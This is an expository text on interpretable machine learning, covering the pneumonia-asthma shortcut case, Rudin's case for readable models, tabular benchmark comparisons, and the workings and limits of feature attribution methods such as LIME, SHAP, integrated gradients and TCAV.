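Developers usually fit the model repeatedly on random samples of the training cases and average the results. The spread between these fits gives rough error bars for each curve.

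### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

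Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why. Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low, it would have taken away the care that made it low.

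A held-out test won't reveal this error, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with that care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated for these patients in the test set and has a Brier score of 0.048. A model that predicts 20%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to admit them, has a worse score of 0.070. Caruana points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care.

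The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually prompt care. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

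Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on 4,352 others. The model had one term for each of 46 features and one for each of ten pairs of features. They also applied the method to a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days.

| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
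|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant to risk, which is still wrong. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, and the data include few who went without it.

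In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team believes the 1990s networks had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody noticed then because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it. This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults its developers weren't looking for, though the paper includes no test of whether an edited model leads to better care.

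Caruana advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and edit its term afterwards. If they drop asthma before training, the curve for a related feature such as wheezing could absorb part of its effect, and the fault would be harder to recognize.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on directly interpretable models, and that these needn't be less accurate. When a table has meaningful features, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. On records from Broward County, Florida, her three-rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial score at the center of the dispute about false positive rates. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Because the model is secret, a judge also can't easily adjust its score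 for facts it leaves out. For example, COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model directly if the company published it.

She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and training again, and a benchmark that keeps the data fixed can't measure those gains.

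Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that when the set of models with nearly equal accuracy is large and varied, at least one of them is probably simple. The same variety that leaves it to chance whether a model relies on a lesion or a tag would then let a developer choose a model that people can read. This seems plausible for predicting rearrest, where even the best models are often wrong. But Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect accurate simple models, not as proof that they exist in any given case, and finding one may take a lot of computing. The set also depends on the best model available, so if someone invents a more accurate method, a readable model that used to qualify may no longer do so.

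Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Accuracy in recent comparisons

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models on six public datasets. XGBoost is a popular boosted-tree program whose models contain too many trees to read. The error is the root-mean-square error, roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value.

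| Dataset | Linear | Boosting machine, curves only | Boosting machine with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.838 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
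| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

The readable model with feature pairs did about as well as XGBoost on four of the six datasets. XGBoost's error was 5% lower for wine and 18% lower for bicycle rentals. Combinations of features matter a great deal for bicycle rentals, and adding pairs halved the readable model's error there.

The simplest models can fall well behind more complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. The better of the two simple models was within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets, but trailed by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

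XGBoost is no longer the strongest competitor to readable models. A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes a new table's labeled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models on small regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. TabPFN, a foundation model, had an average rank of 1.63, an explainable boosting machine 2.26, XGBoost 3.30, a linear model 4.33 and a decision tree 4.78. Jia and colleagues had used TabPFN to choose the boosting machine's feature combinations, so a black box can also help developers build a better readable model.

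The broadest evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected from the 1,053 checked. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A standard random forest is rated 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 methods. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged across datasets.

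| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 regression | 38 classification | Error reduction still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 435 | 1,070 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 | 17.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 2,144 | 1,845 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 | 4.4% |

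These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the boosting machine in about 65% of comparisons, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it in about 98%. The last column is more useful to a buyer because Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. If error means 1 − AUC, a 20.6% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.92. This gain is moderate, but it could mean many more correct diagnoses in a large screening program.

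The claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data is no longer true in general, especially for regression. Rudin's more careful claim that readable models often lose little accuracy still holds on some datasets, but an evaluator has to measure the difference on each task to know whether it holds there. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a poor result with one readable method doesn't show that the others will also do poorly. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

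A measured gap doesn't exactly measure the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. TabArena draws its test cases from the same source as the training cases, so part of a model's lead can come from shortcuts, and correcting the asthma term would lower measured accuracy. However, foundation models also lead on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later periods and new groups. Cheng and colleagues' results for BeyondArena don't include an explainable boosting machine, so they don't show how far readable models fall behind under those conditions.

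### Images and language

An additive model for X-rays would need a curve for every pixel, but the same pixel can show bone in one image and background in another, so its curve would mean nothing. Words have the same problem because their meaning depends on context. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, and images and text are extreme cases. Scoring systems and additive models cannot hold a conversation or write software.

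Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into the networks. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can read the final sum, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and the sum doesn't show why the network treats two parts as alike.

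### What a reader can miss

When features are correlated, a single curve can be misleading. One patient in the readmission study had been admitted 19 times in the past year, 10 times in the past six months and 4 times in the past three. The model had separate curves for these three counts and for the total number of admissions. Together, the four curves added 1.1 to the patient's score, which tripled the odds of readmission. The effect of frequent admission is split across all four curves, so if the developer removed one count and retrained the model, the other curves would change.

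A model's length can also make it hard to read. The readmission model has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their contribution to each patient's risk and showed the top six for three patients, rather than trying to read them all. That helps a doctor with those patients, but a dangerous term that affects only a rare kind of patient could go unnoticed.

Koike argues that even a short additive model can be hard to read because its curves are irregular. His alternative uses 15 terms, each a single smooth peak or valley over one or two features. Its AUC on the income data was 0.912, compared with 0.929 for the boosting machine with pairs, and its error on house prices was 0.589, compared with 0.462. Making even an additive model easier to read can therefore reduce its accuracy.

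Finally, a reader has to know enough to see that a pattern is wrong. The asthma term looks suspicious only to someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other patterns puzzle even experts. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity. The second may occur because doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or it may be an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues propose training on another sample to see whether the second jump persists.

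## Feature attribution and its limits

Nobody can read the hundreds of trees in a boosted-tree model or the millions of weights in a neural network, so evaluators often use feature attribution to find out what such a model relies on. It scores each feature's contribution to an output and doesn't require the developer to give up any accuracy. However, "contribution" can mean several things, and the main methods measure different ones.

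### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which uses a simple linear model to imitate a complex model near one case. For a piece of text, the procedure is:

1. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.
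4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a chosen number of words, and report the weight on each word.

The linear model *g* is the one that minimizes

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Here *f*(*z*) is the complex model's output for copy *z*, and π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. For images, LIME grays out patches instead of deleting words.

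Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME, a feature attribution method, on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME attributed its predictions partly to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The user has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation. If a patient's predicted risk rises with blood pressure overall but dips around the patient's own reading, a narrow neighborhood can give blood pressure a negative weight and a wide one a positive weight. The user also chooses what to delete. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, graying out patches can't reveal this. When the model curves sharply even close to the case, no linear approximation will be accurate, so users should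 check how well *g* matches *f* on the altered copies.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis of SHAP. Imagine knowing nothing about a loan applicant, so that the best available guess is the model's average output, and then learning the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when its turn comes. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

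φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *d* is the number of features, *S* runs through every set of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets and 30 have about a billion, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

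Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula meets three requirements. The attributions and the starting average must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must have an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof does not specify how to choose *v*.

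The feature attributions for a loan applicant depend partly on the choice of comparison group. Suppose a model's predicted chance of repayment rises by 0.2 percentage points for every $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $30,000 gets an attribution of −4 points for income if the group's average income is $50,000, and +1 point if the average is $25,000.

Someone also has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define *v* using people who share the applicant's known features, but this is hard to compute. The usual software instead fills in the unknown features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. This can create combinations that never occur, such as a high income with a very low tax bill.

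### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and a neural network's software can compute it very quickly. It measures only how fast the output would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount, so it can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

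Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input *x*. It averages the slopes along this straight path and multiplies by the distance:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The baseline's effect on the result is easy to overlook. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on a dark spot there, because *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub> is zero.

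| Method | Question | What someone must choose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple linear rule best imitates the model near this case? | The size of the neighborhood, how to remove a feature, how many features to keep | A weight for each feature kept |
| SHAP | How does the gap between this output and the average divide among the features? | The comparison group and how to fill in unknown features | Numbers that add up to the gap |
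| Gradient | How fast does the output change with each feature here? | Only which output to explain | A slope for each feature |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from the baseline's output divide along a straight path? | The baseline | Numbers that add up to the change |

Even two methods that attribute the same total can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one throughout the path from baseline to input. The Shapley values are 1/2 for each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

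### Importance across a whole dataset

Evaluators also want to know what a model relies on overall. Permutation importance, introduced earlier, measures how much shuffling a feature increases the error:

importance of feature *j* = error after shuffling *j* − original error

Partial dependence shows how the average output changes with a feature. To draw the curve for age, a program sets everyone's age to 30, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's outputs, then does the same for 31, 32 and so on:

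PD(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(age *a*, other features of person *i*)

Both methods are less reliable when features are correlated. Setting every patient's age to 80, for example, produces records of pregnant 80-year-olds, and the model's output for them means little because the training data included no such patients. Shuffling ages can produce the same impossible cases.

Permutation importance can also miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a model receives three identical blood pressure readings for each patient and predicts "ill" if at least two are high. Shuffling one reading never changes a prediction, because the other two still agree. Each reading therefore gets an importance of zero, although together they determine every prediction. An evaluator who suspects duplication can shuffle all three together, giving each patient another patient's full set.

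A partial dependence curve can also hide opposite effects because it shows an average. If a drug raises the predicted risk by ten points for half the patients and lowers it by ten for the other half, the curve is flat.

### One attribution, three rules

The earlier example of the lesion and the 95% tag shows what attributions can and can't distinguish. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a scan with both the lesion and the tag is the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). In the first hospital, every scan has both features or neither.

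Suppose the model's output is 1 if the lesion and tag features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first contributes nothing, and the second contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley values are the same if the output is the average of the two features, because each contributes 1/2 in either order. They are also the same if the output is 1 whenever at least one feature is 1.

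| Rule for the output | Shapley values | Output for the scan | Output with the lesion set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both are present | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 if either is present | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

These three models agree on every scan in the first hospital and have the same attributions, but they behave quite differently on a healthy patient whose scan carries a tag. SHAP can still distinguish a model that uses only the lesion from one that uses only the tag, which held-out accuracy couldn't do. The first would have Shapley values of 1 for the lesion and 0 for the tag, and the second would have the reverse. But SHAP can't show how a model that uses both features responds when one of them changes.

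### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline cases.
- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

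SHAP in its usual form has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and some baseline cases must lie outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

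Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for instance that its output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, so they describe the least favorable model that fits each hypothesis. A user who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem states that, for any way of reading the attributions,

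specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than the coin.

Feature attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity can fail to show how a model's output changes near a particular input. Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal 60% minus the model's average output over the baseline cases. If that average is also 60%, the attribution is zero. This can happen whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the applicant's income, because the model's outputs at other incomes can always bring the average to 60%. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

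People do interpret attributions in the way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case result might matter little if real models rarely came close to the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds, picked 20 test cases and computed attributions. In two separate tasks, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the model's output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To check the predictions, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output.

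SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, although the networks were fairly accurate, with average accuracies between 80% and 100% on the seven classification datasets. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests were harsh because they treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

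### What the theorems leave open

SHAP values correctly divide the gap between one output and the average, and the theorems don't contradict this. The theorems also don't apply when the possible models are simple enough. For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the behavior exactly. The main theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one or both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

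In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how simple a model has to be for explanations of its individual predictions to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases for a user who already knows the class of models the model belongs to and its output for one case. SHAP is informative for decision trees whose depth has a known limit, but never for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative if there are limits on both how steep the output can be and how quickly its slope can change. They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple, which would weaken the argument for explaining a complex model instead of training a readable one.

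Their standard is low, because ruling out a single unlikely pattern is enough to meet it. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, and knowing that limit may not help a user much. They suggest giving users extra information about how stable the model's output is, so that users can draw some conclusion about neighboring cases from the attribution for one case.

They also prove that SHAP can be uninformative when two features always match, as the lesion and tag do in the first hospital. SHAP values then depend partly on the model's outputs for scans with only one of the two. Such scans never occur there, so those outputs can change without affecting any real prediction. This is a serious fault for someone trying to understand predictions at the first hospital, but those outputs are the ones to check for problems at the second, where such scans do occur.

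### Asking the model one question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a watermark affects an X-ray model. They have to say how far the watermark's pixels may change (δ) and how large a change in the output matters (ε). They then try *n* random changes within that range and see whether the output ever moves. If the model ignores the watermark, the output never moves, so there are no false alarms. For a single feature, the probability of catching a model that does respond is at least

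1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>n</sup>

where *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 5%, ε = 1% and *L* = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows very fast with the number of features, because the output may move only for a rare combination of changes. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Many useful questions take much less computation to answer. An evaluator can find out whether erasing the tag changes the prediction for a scan by running the model only twice. The matched-pair tests described earlier work the same way. The evaluator knows exactly what the result means, but has to think of the question first, and someone who has never thought about tags won't erase one. Attributions cover every feature at once, so they might still help the evaluator find questions to ask.

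### Maps that ignored the model

For images, researchers usually display attributions as a map that highlights the important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

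After the model's weights were randomized, a person could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map, but the positive and negative attributions were almost uncorrelated with those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging a method by whether its maps look sensible.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes networks trained on shuffled labels, which had to memorize meaningless answers. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten digit still highlighted most of the digit.

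Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map may reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which the relevant object was only part of the picture, such as a photograph of an espresso next to one of a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods, since both passed.

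*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomizing the model's weights. The failures reported in 2018 therefore concern particular methods and images, and are not a general argument against attribution.

### When attributions disagree

An evaluator may run several attribution methods on one prediction and get conflicting answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

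Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by region | LIME and SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |
| News articles, by word | LIME and the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
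| News articles, by word | SHAP and the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |

On the news articles, most pairs of explanation methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or gave no way to decide.

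Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. On the tables, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed closely. So did integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which both measure contributions. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they measure what the evaluator needs to know, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

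Attributions from a single method can also change when a developer retrains the model. *Signal or noise?* reports that networks trained on the same heart tracings with different random seeds were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Equally accurate networks can rely on different cues, and a good method would then give different maps, so the low correlation may not be a fault in the attribution methods.

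Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. With such features, no method can rank every feature, match the individual model and also give the same ranking after retraining. In a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are often closely related, and SHAP may rank income first in about half the retrained copies and the ratio first in the rest. If a lender has to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal, that reason would then depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

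The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cuts the rate of reversed rankings to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. This is a good way to learn what the data and training method tend to produce, but a hospital deploys a single model, which the average doesn't describe.

### Race, sex and proxies

A low attribution for race is poor evidence that a lender's model is fair, because other features can stand in for race. The healthcare model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race as an input, so race could not have received any attribution, but the model still underestimated how ill Black patients were.

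The attribution can also depend on how the software fills in unknown features. Suppose that race and neighborhood match perfectly in a lender's data and the model uses only neighborhood. If SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, neighborhood gets the whole attribution and race gets zero. If it fills them in to match the known ones, each gets half. The model refuses the same people either way. Caraker and colleagues add that using SHAP to look for proxies is unreliable when features are strongly correlated, because retraining the model can reverse the result.

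A high attribution for race or sex doesn't prove unfairness either. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe features that improve a prediction without being related to the outcome. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but blood pressure also rises with age. An accurate model has to correct each reading for the patient's age, so age gets an attribution although age alone doesn't predict the disease. If a blood test has different normal ranges for men and women, a model may likewise need the patient's sex to interpret the result. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence can all give importance to such features. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should first define a correct explanation for a given purpose, then test methods on artificial data where the right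 answer is known.

Several studies reviewed by Günther and colleagues show that developers can make a model's attributions look harmless. An evaluator checking whether a lender's model is fair should therefore compare its decisions and errors across groups, even if race has an attribution of zero.

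## Whether explanations expose a fault nobody suspected

Erasing a suspected tag and rerunning the model tests only a cue the evaluator has already thought of. Several well-known cases suggest that explanations can also draw attention to a cue nobody suspected.

### The wolf in the snow

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the ten were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

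| | Before seeing LIME's explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the task was easy. Nearly half the students had thought of snow from the ten pictures alone, and the model had misclassified two of those pictures in a way that suggested it was relying on snow. If every wolf in the pictures had stood in snow and no husky had, the students would have had no mistakes to learn from.

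*LIMEtree* (2020) also questions whether LIME's picture of the husky proves the shortcut. LIME removes a patch by filling it with the patch's average color, and a patch of snow filled with off-white still looks like snow. The model's output may therefore hardly change, whether or not the model relies on snow. This makes the 60 extra photographs better evidence of the shortcut than the explanation.

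Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more realistic test with their classifier, which relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They trained a second version after removing many of those words, then tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

| | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

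The classifier with the higher held-out accuracy was the worse of the two. People recruited online without machine learning expertise compared explanations of both and usually picked the better one. In another experiment, similar people read explanations of the original classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of marking and retraining, which took about 11 minutes in total, the new classifiers did much better on the web pages than the original.

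This is good evidence that explanations can expose a fault that nobody has pointed out beforehand. The features were words, which helped because a person who knows nothing about machine learning can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives two medical examples. One is the hospital mortality model that gave weight to a priest's visit. The other is a study that used saliency maps and other methods to examine models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images, and found that they relied on shortcuts. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), such audits have repeatedly found hidden faults in otherwise accurate models. But a list of successes can't show how often someone examines a faulty model's explanations and finds nothing wrong.

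### Testing for a concept

An attribution map for an X-ray gives a number to each pixel, but doctors think in terms of fractures and lesions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) that measures whether a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, the user follows these steps:

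1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures of the concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record its activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the striped pictures, is the concept vector *v*.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if its activations moved slightly in that direction.
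5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would rise.

If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations that picture *x* produces and *h* for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, then

sensitivity of picture *x* = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity) / (number of zebra pictures)

The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1, as does one that raises them all a great deal.

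Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks whose cues could also be measured without it. The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on the image, and the captions matched the pictures more often for some networks than for others. A network that stayed accurate on pictures without captions must have been using the image. The paper reports results for cabs and cucumbers, and for both classes the TCAV scores closely matched the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions.

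Fifty people then tried to identify the more important cue from attribution maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a sign typical of moderate disease also raised the model's score for "mild", and a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The test data had already revealed the error, and TCAV offered a possible reason for it. TCAV is useful here because a developer can't easily add or remove such a sign in a photograph of an eye to test its effect, as they could with a printed tag.

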